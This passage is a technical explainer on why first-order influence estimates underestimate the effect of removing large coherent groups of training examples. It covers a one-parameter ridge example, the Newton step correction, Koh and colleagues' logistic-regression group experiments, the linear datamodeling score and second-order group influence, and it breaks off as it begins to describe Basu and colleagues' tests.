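# Accuracy of first-order influence estimates when removing large groups of training examples

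## How an influence estimate predicts the effect of removing data

An influence estimate predicts how a trained machine-learning model would change if certain examples were removed from its training data. Computing it requires only the trained model and derivatives of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find data points that had too much effect on a regression. Machine-learning researchers now use it to trace a model's outputs back to training examples. Some also use it for machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to turn a trained model into the one that training would have produced without a chosen set of examples, called the forget set.

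An influence estimate extrapolates from how fast the model starts to change as the weight of the chosen examples is reduced, assuming that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero. In simple models, this assumption usually causes little error for one example among thousands. It can be badly wrong for a large group, especially a coherent one, whose members share a feature, class, source or topic.

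An influence estimate should be checked separately for whether it ranks groups correctly by importance, whether it gets the size of the effect right, and whether the software computed the derivative correctly. An estimate may rank the groups correctly and still be ten times too small for the biggest of them. It may also be wrong because of an error in the computed derivative, which is a real risk in neural networks and is unrelated to group size.

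### The reference: retraining without the examples

Suppose a training set has n examples, and write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the summed loss, usually with a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that pulls the parameters towards zero. Next, pick a quantity of interest f(θ), such as the model's prediction or its loss on one test example. The actual effect of removing a group W is the difference that real retraining makes:

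actual effect = f(parameters trained without W) − f(θ̂)

For a single example this is the leave-one-out effect, and for several examples removed together it is the group effect.

If the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), retraining always gives the same model. But two training runs of a neural network on the same data end with different parameters when the random starting values or the order of the examples differ, so the retraining result used as the reference has to be an average over several runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the variance due to the random seed was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of training subset. For the language model BERT on a sentence-pair task,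 the ratio was 0.19.

### The influence formula

Give every example in W the weight 1 − t. At t = 0 the training set is complete, and at t = 1 the group is gone. For each t in between, let θ(t) minimise the reweighted loss, so that the gradient of that loss at θ(t) is zero. Now increase t slightly. The group's gradients lose some of their weight, and the parameters move, which changes every gradient at a rate given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (penalty included). For the total to stay at zero the two changes must cancel:

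H θ′(0) − g = 0, and therefore θ′(0) = H⁻¹g

Here g is the sum of the removed examples' gradients at θ̂. Extrapolating in a straight line from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the influence estimate:

predicted change in the parameters = H⁻¹g
predicted effect on f = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g

*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) derives the same approximation from the implicit function theorem for arbitrary weights on the training examples, so it also applies to duplicated or resampled data. The derivation requires smooth losses and an invertible Hessian. The sign of the influence can differ in older papers because statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example.

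The gradient g measures how strongly the group was pulling on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into how far the parameters move. The same pull moves them further in a direction where the loss is flat than in one where it curves steeply. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In the paper's example of a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the Hessian makes every training image of a 7 look helpful for classifying a test image of a 7, even though many of the harmful training images are also 7s.

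The Hessian also accounts for most of the computation. With n training examples and p parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Practitioners use approximations instead, so the derivative they compute may be inaccurate.

The formula depends on W only through g, which is a sum, so the predicted effect of a group is the sum of the predicted effects of its members. This property is called additivity. After solving one linear system for the chosen f and taking one inner product per training example, one can predict the effect of removing any group by adding its members' scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, note that a first-order expansion in the example weights is the same as an assumption of additivity. The exception is when f itself depends on the group. Koh, Ang and colleagues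 (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, give the example of the loss on the removed examples, which needs a new calculation for each group.

Because influence estimates are additive, they can be inaccurate for groups of examples. If a dataset contains ten near-copies of a document, deleting one changes little because nine remain. The estimate for deleting all ten is ten times that small change, which can be much less than the actual effect.

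### A worked example with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter b and a topic made up of 100 training examples, all with target 1. Training minimises half the summed squared error plus a ridge penalty of 5b²:

½ Σ(b − 1)² + 5b²

Each of the 100 examples contributes a curvature of 1 and the penalty contributes 10, so H = 110. The derivative 100(b − 1) + 10b is zero at b = 100/110 = 0.909. The penalty moves b towards 0 from the value of 1 that the examples alone would give.

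At this value of b, the gradient of each example is b − 1 = −0.0909, so the influence estimate for removing k examples is −0.0909k/110. Retraining on the other 100 − k examples gives b = (100 − k)/(110 − k), so b actually changes by −0.0909k/(110 − k).

| Examples removed | Predicted change in b | Actual change in b | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.00083 | −0.00083 | 1.01 |
| 10 | −0.0083 | −0.0091 | 1.10 |
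| 50 | −0.041 | −0.076 | 1.83 |
| 90 | −0.074 | −0.409 | 5.50 |
| 100 | −0.083 | −0.909 | 11.00 |

The ratio in the last column is 110/(110 − k). When the whole topic is removed, only the penalty remains and b drops to 0, but the estimate puts it at 0.826. Someone relying on the estimate would conclude that deleting every example of the topic barely weakens what the model learned from it.

Both expressions have the same numerator, so the estimate accounts exactly for the pull of the removed examples. But each removal also reduces the curvature by one, because fewer examples are left to constrain b. Retraining therefore divides by the remaining curvature, 110 − k, while the estimate divides by 110 regardless of k.

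The same thing happens along the path from t = 0 to t = 1. When all 100 examples lose weight together, b first falls at a rate of 0.083 per unit of t, but by the end it falls at a rate of 10, which is 121 times as fast. It is still 0.5 when nine tenths of the weight is gone, and it drops to zero as the last tenth is removed. The derivative at t = 0 is correct, but it does not reflect this later acceleration.

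Replacing the derivative with actual leave-one-out retraining would not improve the estimate either. The actual effects of the 100 single removals add up to −0.083, the same as the influence estimate to three decimal places, but the effect of removing all 100 together is −0.909.

The estimate is much more accurate for a random group. If the 100 topic examples are in a dataset of 10,000 whose other members have no effect on b, removing 100 examples at random removes one topic example on average. The curvature falls from 110 to 109, and the estimate is off by about 1%. The drop fraction, the share of the training set removed, is also 1% when the whole topic is removed, but the estimate is then off by a factor of 11. Removing a random tenth of the data gives a ratio of about 1.1, and removing a random half gives about 1.83, so random removals do eventually become a problem, but they must be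 far larger than a coherent group to cause a comparable error. Koh and colleagues expected small errors for random groups from large datasets for similar reasons, and worried about clusters in which removing one point changes little but removing all of them changes a lot.

The ratio also applies beyond this toy model. Koh and colleagues prove that when k copies of one training point are removed from a linear classifier's training data, correcting the curvature multiplies the influence estimate by 1/(1 − kc), where c depends on how much of the curvature in that point's direction a single copy supplies. In the example, c is 1/110. They also show that the factor cannot exceed 1 plus the largest curvature of the data divided by the penalty strength, so a weaker penalty allows a larger error. In the example, this limit is 1 + 100/10 = 11, and removing the whole topic reaches it.

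Giordano and colleagues bound the error in the parameters for a much wider class of models. Let δ be the largest change that the reweighting makes to the average gradient or the average Hessian. If δ is small enough, the error is at most a constant times δ². This is consistent with the example, where the error is roughly proportional to k² when k is small. When the number of removed examples is fixed, as in removing a single example, the bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. It need not shrink when the removed group is a constant fraction of the data.

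### The Newton step

The example suggests an obvious repair, which is to use the curvature of the data that remain. Write H₋ for the Hessian of the training loss without the removed examples, still evaluated at the original parameters. The Newton step is then

predicted change in the parameters = H₋⁻¹g

In the example, the Newton step estimate is −0.0909k/(110 − k), which equals the actual change for every k. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, since Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. Under other losses, such as logistic regression's, the curvature also changes as the parameters move, so the Newton step is an approximation too.

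The Newton step takes much more computation than an influence estimate because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, while an influence estimate can reuse the same one for every group. It is also not additive, so the scores for single examples do not sum to the score of the group. The name can be confusing because Koh and Liang also describe the ordinary influence formula as a single Newton step, but theirs uses the Hessian of all the data.

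### Origins in regression diagnostics

Rubinstein and Hopkins trace precursors of the idea to the 1940s. John Tukey's 1958 jackknife recomputed a statistic with data points left out. In an unpublished 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Louis Jaeckel changed the points' weights infinitesimally instead of leaving points out, and called this the infinitesimal jackknife. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to describe its local robustness. Neither the jackknife nor Hampel's work began with the question of deleting large blocks of data.

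Deletion itself became a focus in linear regression, where its effect can be computed exactly. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) used a closed formula for the change in the fitted coefficients when one data point is removed. The change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point itself. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) compared the derivative with exact deletion. The exact change is 1/(1 − h) times the derivative at full weight, and the derivative at zero weight is 1/(1 − h)² times the derivative at full weight. If the 100 topic examples above are treated as one heavy data point, these factors are 11 and 121, as in the worked example.

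Leverage also explains why the influence estimate is usually accurate for single removals in this setting. Welsch and Kuh show that the leverages sum to the number of parameters p, so the average over n data points is p/n. A regression with ten coefficients and ten thousand data points has an average leverage of 0.001, so for a typical point the estimate from the derivative nearly matches the effect of deletion. But they warned that checking one row at a time can miss several influential rows that act together, and that examples of this are easy to construct.

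Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) extended such checks to logistic regression, using quantities that an ordinary fit already produces. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the use of the Newton step to estimate removal effects to this work. According to Koh and colleagues, Pregibon also noticed that influence estimates tend to be conservative, meaning that they have the right sign but are too small, as in the example.

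When Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017, they tested it on single removals. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, chose a test image that it misclassified, and picked the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on the loss for that test image. They then removed each training image separately and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

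### Yardsticks for accuracy

The simplest measure is the absolute error, the gap between the predicted and actual effects in the units of f. Dividing the actual effect by the predicted one, as in the table, gives the factor by which the prediction is off. Most published evaluations instead report a correlation across many groups. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of predicted and actual effects follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so an estimate that is always ten times too small still has a correlation of 1. Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, a rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, so it cannot measure whether their magnitudes are right.

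The worked example shows how much the measures can differ. Its ten groups contain 10, 20 and so on up to 100 topic examples. The predicted and actual effects both grow with group size, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is about 0.81, and the prediction for the largest group is too small by a factor of 11. If the groups stop at 50 examples, the Pearson correlation rises to about 0.99, even though the prediction for the largest group is little more than half of the actual effect.

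Rank correlation stays high as long as the groups with larger predicted effects also have larger actual ones. This can fail when removing some groups takes away all the data that informs a direction in parameter space, while removing others leaves plenty. For example, the model could have a second topic with 40 examples, its own parameter c and the same penalty, with f = b + c. Removing 30 of those 40 examples has a predicted effect of −0.12 and an actual effect of −0.30. Removing all 100 examples of the original topic has a smaller predicted effect, −0.083, but its actual effect is −0.909, about three times that of the first group, so the estimate ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues used synthetic data to build counterexamples on the same principle, although the estimates ranked the real groups they tested in logistic regression well.

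For neural networks, the standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Computing it requires retraining the model on random, equal-sized subsets of the training set. For a given test example, the predicted output for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of the training examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough.

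Training noise lowers the score even when the estimate is perfect. Vary and colleagues show that, for the Pearson version with R training runs averaged per subset, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + v/R), where v is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance. At v = 3.43, their typical value for CIFAR-10, a perfect predictor would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Noise lowers the Spearman version in much the same way. Scores from different models or protocols are hard to compare without correcting for this noise, and Vary and colleagues give a correction that works with as few as two runs per subset.

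A low LDS also doesn't show whether the linear extrapolation failed or the software computed the derivative poorly. Because LDS sums attribution scores, it can underrate a method that does not treat the effects of examples as additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports a nonlinear predictor whose direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes of retraining, on one task with eight groups of training data. The correlation was 0.386 when the same predictor was reduced to summed scores.

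The use of random subsets is the larger reason the LDS can miss errors in predicting the effect of deleting a topic. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them on the topic, nearly every random half contains between 35 and 65 topic examples. Halves with more topic examples always have a higher b and a higher predicted b, so the influence estimate for b gets a perfect LDS of 1. But none of the halves comes close to having no topic examples, and in that case the same estimate is wrong by a factor of 11.

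## Coherent groups in logistic regression

Earlier tests of influence estimates in machine learning had mostly removed one example at a time. Koh and colleagues removed groups of up to a quarter of the training set and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. They made most of the groups coherent so that the estimates would be as inaccurate as possible. The estimates still ranked the groups in nearly the right order, but they were usually too small.

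### Models, groups and measured quantities

The models were logistic regressions, or softmax regressions when there were more than two classes, with a ridge penalty. Their training loss is strictly convex, so retraining on the same data always gives the same parameters, and software can compute the derivative accurately. Almost all of the gap between predicted and actual effects therefore comes from the first-order extrapolation. For each dataset, Koh and colleagues chose one of ten penalty strengths by cross-validation.

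| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict readmission to hospital | 20,000 | 127 | 68% |
| Enron | Detect spam email | 4,137 | about 3,300 | 96% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text links a chemical to a disease as its cause | 24,177 | about 330 | 67–68% |

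The study formed groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from one cluster in the space of features
- examples from one cluster in the space of loss gradients
- random examples from a single class
- random examples from the whole dataset, for comparison
- examples with a large positive predicted effect on the loss for a particular test example
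- examples with a large negative predicted effect on that loss

Each of the first five methods produced 100 groups per dataset, with sizes spaced evenly from 0.25% to 25% of the training set. The smallest groups contained four or five photographs, in Dogfish, and the largest contained 13,750 digits, in MNIST. The last two methods each produced 100 groups for each of six test examples, three chosen at random and the three with the highest loss. This makes 1,700 groups per dataset, or slightly fewer for MNIST, where each digit makes up only about a tenth of the data, too little for the largest single-class groups. The researchers retrained the model once for each group, more than 8,000 times in all.

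For each group, they compared the predicted and actual changes in three quantities. The test prediction is the score θᵀx that the model gives a test example x before converting the score into a probability. The test loss is the loss on that example. The self-loss is the total loss on the removed examples, and removing them never decreases it. The change in self-loss, averaged over all groups of a given size, shows how much worse the model does on examples it hasn't trained on, which is what cross-validation tries to measure.

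### Ranking and size on the constructed groups

Koh and colleagues plotted predicted against actual effects for the test example with the highest loss. They plotted all three quantities on four datasets, but only the two losses on MNIST, because a multi-class model has no single score. Across these 14 plots, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. More typical test examples gave similar results.

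The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small. The researchers say the absolute and relative errors can be "quite large", but they give no average factor for the underestimate. They suggest that the estimate could serve as an approximate lower bound on the actual effect. A developer could then treat a large predicted effect as a sign that removing the group matters, but a small prediction wouldn't rule out a large actual effect.

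The correlations are probably higher than they would be among groups of equal size. Sizes varied a hundredfold, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, so the estimates can rank a 20% group above a 1% group even if they can't distinguish between two 10% groups. This variation in size raises the correlation most for self-loss, where all the effects have the same sign. For test predictions, the estimates must also get the sign right, because removing different groups of the same size can shift a prediction in opposite directions.

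Many of the coherent groups also left similar examples in the training set. The researchers sampled each cluster-based group at random from a cluster at least as large as the group, and they sampled each high-influence group from a pool at least one and a half times the group's size. The leftover members still constrain the model in the directions that the group informed. Deleting a whole topic is likely to be a harder test, because nothing similar may remain.

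The one exception to underestimation occurred when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example. The predicted reduction could then be larger than the actual one, because the loss curves upwards as a function of the score, while the influence estimate follows its tangent.

When a test example has a score of 0, a binary model gives each class a probability of one half. The loss is log 2, or 0.69, and it changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of score. Suppose the estimate predicts that the score will move by 2, but it actually moves by 3. If the score moves towards the wrong class, the predicted change in loss is +1.0 and the actual change is +2.36. If it moves towards the right class, the predicted change is −1.0 and the actual change is −0.64. A fall of 1.0 is impossible because the loss starts at 0.69 and cannot go below zero. The same error in the score therefore makes the estimate understate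 the size of the change in loss in the first case and overstate it in the second.

Using the estimate only to predict the parameters, then computing the loss at those parameters, can reduce this error. In the example, this gives +1.43 and −0.57, both closer to the actual changes. Koh and colleagues recommend the method for test loss but found it helped little with self-loss. It requires more computation, and its estimates are no longer additive. It also isn't needed for ranking groups by their effect on one test example in a binary model, because the loss either always rises or always falls as the score increases.

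The researchers also repeated the comparison at a range of penalty strengths on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a tenth of MNIST. Errors shrank and correlations generally rose as the penalty grew stronger.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

The study also tested groups that arise in practice, where someone might want to know what a particular source contributed. In the CDR data, the labels come from 28 labelling functions, small programs that read a text and either label it or abstain. Each function can give only one label, positive or negative. Another research team had derived the functions from people's written explanations of their own classifications.

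For each labelling function, Koh and colleagues grouped the examples it had labelled. They retrained the model without each group and measured the effect on the total test loss, separately for positive and negative test examples. The predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 1, but the predictions were too small, as they were for the constructed groups.

Functions that labelled more texts had more influence, but more precise functions did not. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance, since removing a function that outputs many positive labels makes the model worse on positive test examples and better on negative ones. Because influence rose with group size, size alone predicts much of the ranking, and a perfect correlation on 28 groups is weaker evidence than it seems. When several functions labelled the same text, the training set contained one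 copy for each function, with the weight divided equally, so removing one function's group left the other copies in place.

The second case was MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each of 380 crowdworkers wrote some of the second sentences. The researchers removed one worker's examples at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in total test loss. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the test genres.

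In this dataset, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence, so group size alone could not be used to rank the workers. This may be one reason why the correlations were lower than for the constructed groups. Influence also depended on genre. If a worker's examples helped on fiction, face-to-face conversation and texts about the September 11 attacks, they tended to hurt on travel, government and letters, and vice versa.

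The most prolific worker wrote about 35,000 examples, 9% of the training set. Koh and colleagues report that this worker had negative influence, and that removing all of these examples and retraining made overall test performance worse. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the published paper plots influence on test set loss, and by its definition a negative value predicts that removal will lower the loss, which would normally improve performance. The appendix also says this worker lowered performance on many genres. The reported retraining result suggests that removal hurt performance, but the case is too unclear to count as a correct prediction of the direction of the effect.

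### Separating the two sources of error

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues put the Newton step between the estimate and retraining. The Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data but still evaluates it at the original parameters. The error then splits into two parts:

actual − predicted = (actual − Newton) + (Newton − predicted)

The first part arises because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move. The second arises mainly because the influence estimate still includes the curvature of the removed examples.

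For the first part, the researchers prove this bound for a group of k examples:

|actual − Newton| ≤ n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³

C_f limits how fast the quantity of interest f can change with the parameters, C_H limits how fast an example's Hessian can change, and C_ℓ is the largest gradient norm of any training example. σ_min is the smallest curvature of the loss on the training data in any direction, and λ is the penalty strength.

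The proof first bounds the length of the Newton step by kC_ℓ/(σ_min + λ), the largest possible total gradient divided by the smallest curvature. After the step, the gradient of the remaining loss is at most nC_H/2 times the squared length of the step, and it would be zero if the loss were quadratic. Because the loss is curved, a small gradient means that the minimum is close, so the bound on the gradient also limits the distance to the retrained parameters. Multiplying this limit by C_f gives the bound on f.

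The proof assumes that the remaining loss has curvature of at least σ_min + λ in every direction. Removing a group can break this assumption, since the group may have supplied most of the curvature in some direction. Only the penalty's contribution λ is certain to remain, so a safe version of the bound divides by λ³, which makes it much looser when the penalty is weak. Rubinstein and Hopkins later required strong curvature only near the Newton step instead of everywhere.

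The first part of the error was small. The Newton step closely matched retraining on Enron, Dogfish and CDR, and was somewhat less accurate on Diabetes. Most of the underestimation on these four datasets must therefore come from the second part, the same loss of curvature that causes all the error in the one-parameter ridge example. The researchers did not compute the Newton step for MNIST or MultiNLI because it would have taken too long.

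### How lost curvature enlarges the effect

Let H_W be the curvature that the removed group supplies, so that the remaining curvature is H − H_W. The second part of the error is then

Newton − predicted = ∇fᵀ H^(−1/2) D H^(−1/2) g + error from the curvature of f

with D = (I − H^(−1/2) H_W H^(−1/2))⁻¹ − I

The matrix H^(−1/2) H_W H^(−1/2) gives the group's curvature as a share of the total curvature, including the penalty's. If the group supplies a share s of the curvature in one of this matrix's principal directions, the Newton step moves the rescaled parameters 1/(1 − s) times as far in that direction as the influence estimate does. A share of one half doubles the movement, and a share of nine tenths makes it ten times as large. Because the penalty always supplies some of the curvature, the group's share is at most σ_max/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest curvature of the data in any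 direction, and the multiplier is at most 1 + σ_max/λ.

As in the ridge example, the error therefore depends on the group's share of the curvature rather than its share of the examples. Adding examples reverses the bias. New examples increase the curvature, so the estimate tends to overstate the added group's effect.

For self-loss, the formula guarantees underestimation, up to the higher-order terms. The gradient of the self-loss is g, the same vector that drives the change in parameters, so the predicted effect is gᵀH⁻¹g, which cannot be negative. Since every multiplier is at least 1, correcting the curvature can only increase it. The self-loss is itself convex, which increases it further. Apart from a term that depends on third derivatives of the self-loss, Koh and colleagues obtain

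predicted ≤ Newton ≤ (1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²)) × predicted

On a plot of predicted against actual effects, these limits form a cone that starts at the origin, and all groups must lie approximately inside it. The lower limit explains why influence estimates of cross-validation error came out too low, a bias that earlier studies had observed but not explained.

For test predictions, the earlier result for copies of one training example follows from the same formula. The copies' gradients and curvature lie along a single direction, so removing them makes the predicted parameter change larger without changing its direction. The predicted effect on every test example is therefore multiplied by the same factor, which is again at most 1 + σ_max/λ. This factor also depends on how confidently the model classifies the copied example. In logistic regression, for a given norm of the feature vector,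 an example contributes the most curvature near the decision boundary and almost none when the model classifies it with near certainty.

These limits are loose when the penalty is weak. In the CDR experiment, λ was 0.0001 per training example. If the largest curvature of the data were 0.1 per example, σ_max/λ would be 1,000. The Newton effect of removing copies could then be anywhere between 1 and 1,001 times the predicted effect, and for self-loss the upper limit would be about 500,000 times. A cone that wide allows almost any ranking of the groups. Koh and colleagues note that σ_max/λ was large in their experiments, yet the groups lay along a narrow curve inside the cone.

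### Two ways for the ranking to fail

For a test prediction and a group of different examples, even this wide cone no longer applies. The Newton step can scale the movement by different amounts in different directions, which changes its overall direction as well as its length.

Suppose the influence estimate moves one parameter by +1 and another by −0.5, and the test prediction is the sum of the two parameters. The estimated effect on the test prediction is +0.5. If the group supplied a tenth of the curvature for the first parameter and nine tenths for the second, and the parameters don't interact, the Newton step moves them by +1.11 and −5. This changes the test prediction by −3.89, so the influence estimate had the wrong sign.

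Koh and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which this happens. They drew 60 examples from each of two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 60 dimensions and trained a classifier with a penalty of 0.001. For every pair of training examples, they computed the change in parameters using both the influence estimate and the Newton step. They kept the 120 pairs, out of 7,140, for which the two changes differed most in direction. They then solved for a test example on which the predicted and Newton effects would be nearly uncorrelated. For some of the pairs, the effects had opposite signs.

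The researchers chose both the groups and the test example to make the estimate fail, so the result shows that it can fail, but not how often. But each group contained only two examples, so removing only a small fraction of the training data does not guarantee that the estimate has the correct sign. With only two training examples per dimension, a pair can supply much of the curvature in some direction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) likewise notes that influence estimates become less accurate when the number of features approaches or exceeds the number of examples.

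In the second counterexample, the predicted effects have the right signs but the wrong ranking. The training set contains many copies of four distinct points, with one point from each class on each of two perpendicular axes. Each group consists of copies of one point, so the result for copies applies and the predicted effect is always too small. Because the axes are perpendicular, removing points from one doesn't affect the curvature along the other. The researchers chose the points' distances from the origin so that the multiplier grows quickly on one axis and slowly on the other.

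For a test example that depends equally on both axes, the plot of predicted against Newton effects shows two separate lines. The estimate ranks groups correctly within each line, but when two groups are on different lines, the one with the smaller predicted effect can have the larger Newton effect. This happens because, as in the earlier example with two topics, the multiplier is large when few examples remain in the direction of the removed ones.

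Both counterexamples approximate retraining with a Newton step. They therefore give exactly the error from ignoring the curvature lost when the group is removed, but they apply to the actual effects of removal only as far as the Newton step is accurate.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory explains why influence estimates tend to be too small much better than it explains why they rank real groups so well. Under a weak penalty, the multiplier could differ by a factor of hundreds between two groups with the same predicted effect, which would make the ranking unreliable. The multiplier evidently did not vary this way on the real datasets. The estimates would rank groups correctly if the multiplier were similar for all groups or rose steadily with the predicted effect. It would be more likely to be similar across groups if examples like the removed ones remained in the training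 set, because no direction would then lose nearly all of its curvature.

Koh and colleagues do not establish how much of the correlation comes from the models, the datasets or the way they chose the groups. They suspect that real data have some statistical property that the synthetic examples lack, and they regard the accuracy of the Newton step as a promising lead. That accuracy implies that the first and second derivatives at the original parameters contain most of the information needed to predict a group's effect, even when the influence estimate gets the size of that effect wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins have since explained why the Newton step is more accurate than the influence estimate in logistic regression with Gaussian features, but they analyze the size of the error in the parameters, not the ranking of groups.

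The evidence also comes only from convex models, and some of them were weak. The MultiNLI classifier averaged the word vectors in each sentence and reached an accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 64.7% for a simple neural network that used the same kind of word vectors. Koh and colleagues did not test whether the correct ranking and the underestimation also occur in neural networks, and listed this as an open question.

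## Adding terms for interactions between removed examples

The influence estimate is the first term of a series, so an obvious way to improve it is to add the next term. The Newton step was accurate in Koh and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this could work in linear models. The next term depends on pairs of removed examples, so the estimate is no longer additive. In linear models, the two-term estimate matches the results of retraining better than the influence estimate does, but it is still far too small when the removed group supplied nearly all the curvature in some direction.

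### Redundancy and complementarity

The effect of removing two examples together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their leave-one-out effects. It is larger when the examples are redundant, as with near-copies of a document. If training on either of two documents is enough for a model to answer a question, each leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing both leaves the model unable to answer it.

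The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects when the examples are complementary, meaning that the model needs both. One document might name the town where a person was born, and another the country that the town is in. If either is removed, the model can no longer answer "In which country was this person born?" Removing the other as well does no further harm, so the sum counts the same loss twice.

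Let z₁ and z₂ each be 1 if the corresponding document is present and 0 if not. The model's success is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ in the redundant case and z₁z₂ in the complementary case. Both expressions contain the product z₁z₂, which no sum of separate scores can reproduce. The 100 topic examples in the one-parameter ridge model are redundant in this sense.

### A second-order term for the parameters

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived the next term for groups. Their reweighting keeps the total weight of the training data constant. If p is the drop fraction, the weights are

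removed examples: 1 + ε
remaining examples: 1 − pε/(1 − p)

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss. At ε = −1 the group has weight 0 and each remaining example has weight 1/(1 − p), so the loss is the average over the remaining data.

Write the minimiser as θ̂ + εa + ε²c, with higher powers of ε left out. As before, H is the Hessian of the full training loss, H_W is the removed group's part of it, and g is the sum of the group's gradients. The gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero for every ε, so the terms in ε and the terms in ε² must each cancel separately. This gives

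a = −H⁻¹g / (1 − p)
c = (pI − H⁻¹H_W) a / (1 − p)

The formula for c omits a term containing the third derivatives of the loss. Basu and colleagues assume this term is small, and it is zero for a quadratic loss.

Removal means ε = −1, which reverses the sign of the first term and leaves the sign of the second unchanged, because ε² = 1. The predicted change in the parameters is therefore

−a + c = [(1 − 2p) H⁻¹g + H⁻¹H_W H⁻¹g] / (1 − p)²

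The cross term H⁻¹H_W H⁻¹g is easiest to read from right to left. The removal first moves the parameters by H⁻¹g. This changes the removed examples' gradients by H_W H⁻¹g, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts that change into a further parameter movement. Since H_W and g are both sums over the group, the product expands into one term for each pair of members.

The paper's main theorem has the wrong sign for removal. It gives the sum a + c, which is the value when the group's weight is doubled (ε = +1). Reversing the sign of the whole sum doesn't fix this, because the cross term would then shrink the estimate when it should enlarge it. The formula that Basu and colleagues later use to select influential groups has the correct signs and matches the one above.

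For a random group from a large dataset, H_W is close to pH, so c is close to zero and the prediction is H⁻¹g/(1 − p). If the loss is quadratic, this is also the exact answer. The second-order term therefore corrects the prediction when a group's share of the curvature differs from its share of the examples.

The correction can make the estimate worse when a group contains more than half of the data but supplies little of the curvature in some direction. If the group contains 60% of the data (p = 0.6) and supplies a tenth of the curvature in that direction, the formula multiplies H⁻¹g by −0.63 there, while the exact factor for a quadratic loss is 1.11.

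### Why two terms are too few for a whole topic

When p is small, the formula reduces to H⁻¹g + H⁻¹H_W H⁻¹g. Leaving the other examples' weights unchanged gives the same two terms. In the ridge example, H is 110 and H_W is k when k topic examples are removed, so adding the second term multiplies the influence estimate by 1 + k/110.

| Examples removed | Influence estimate | With second term | Actual change in b | Share of actual change predicted by two terms |
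|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.008 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 99% |
| 50 | −0.041 | −0.060 | −0.076 | 79% |
| 90 | −0.074 | −0.135 | −0.409 | 33% |
| 100 | −0.083 | −0.158 | −0.909 | 17% |

The second term removes about half of the error for 50 examples but less than a tenth of it for the whole topic. If the second term had the wrong sign, the estimate for the whole topic would be −0.0075, much worse than the influence estimate alone.

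The reason is that the full series is geometric. If the group supplies a share s of the curvature in some direction, the Newton step multiplies the influence estimate by

1/(1 − s) = 1 + s + s² + s³ + …

The influence estimate keeps only the first term of the series 1 + s + s² + …, and the second-order estimate keeps the first two. The first j terms add up to a fraction 1 − sʲ of the total. For s = 0.5, four terms are enough to reach 90% of the total. Removing the whole topic gives s = 100/110, which requires 25 terms to reach 90%, and s = 0.99 requires 230 terms.

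A truncated series works well when s is small, because each term is much smaller than the one before. When s is close to 1, the terms shrink so slowly that the discarded ones make up most of the effect.

### Tests with linear models and a small neural network

Basu and colleagues compared both estimates with retraining in logistic regression, mainly for the loss on a misclassified test example. They measured accuracy by Pearson correlation.

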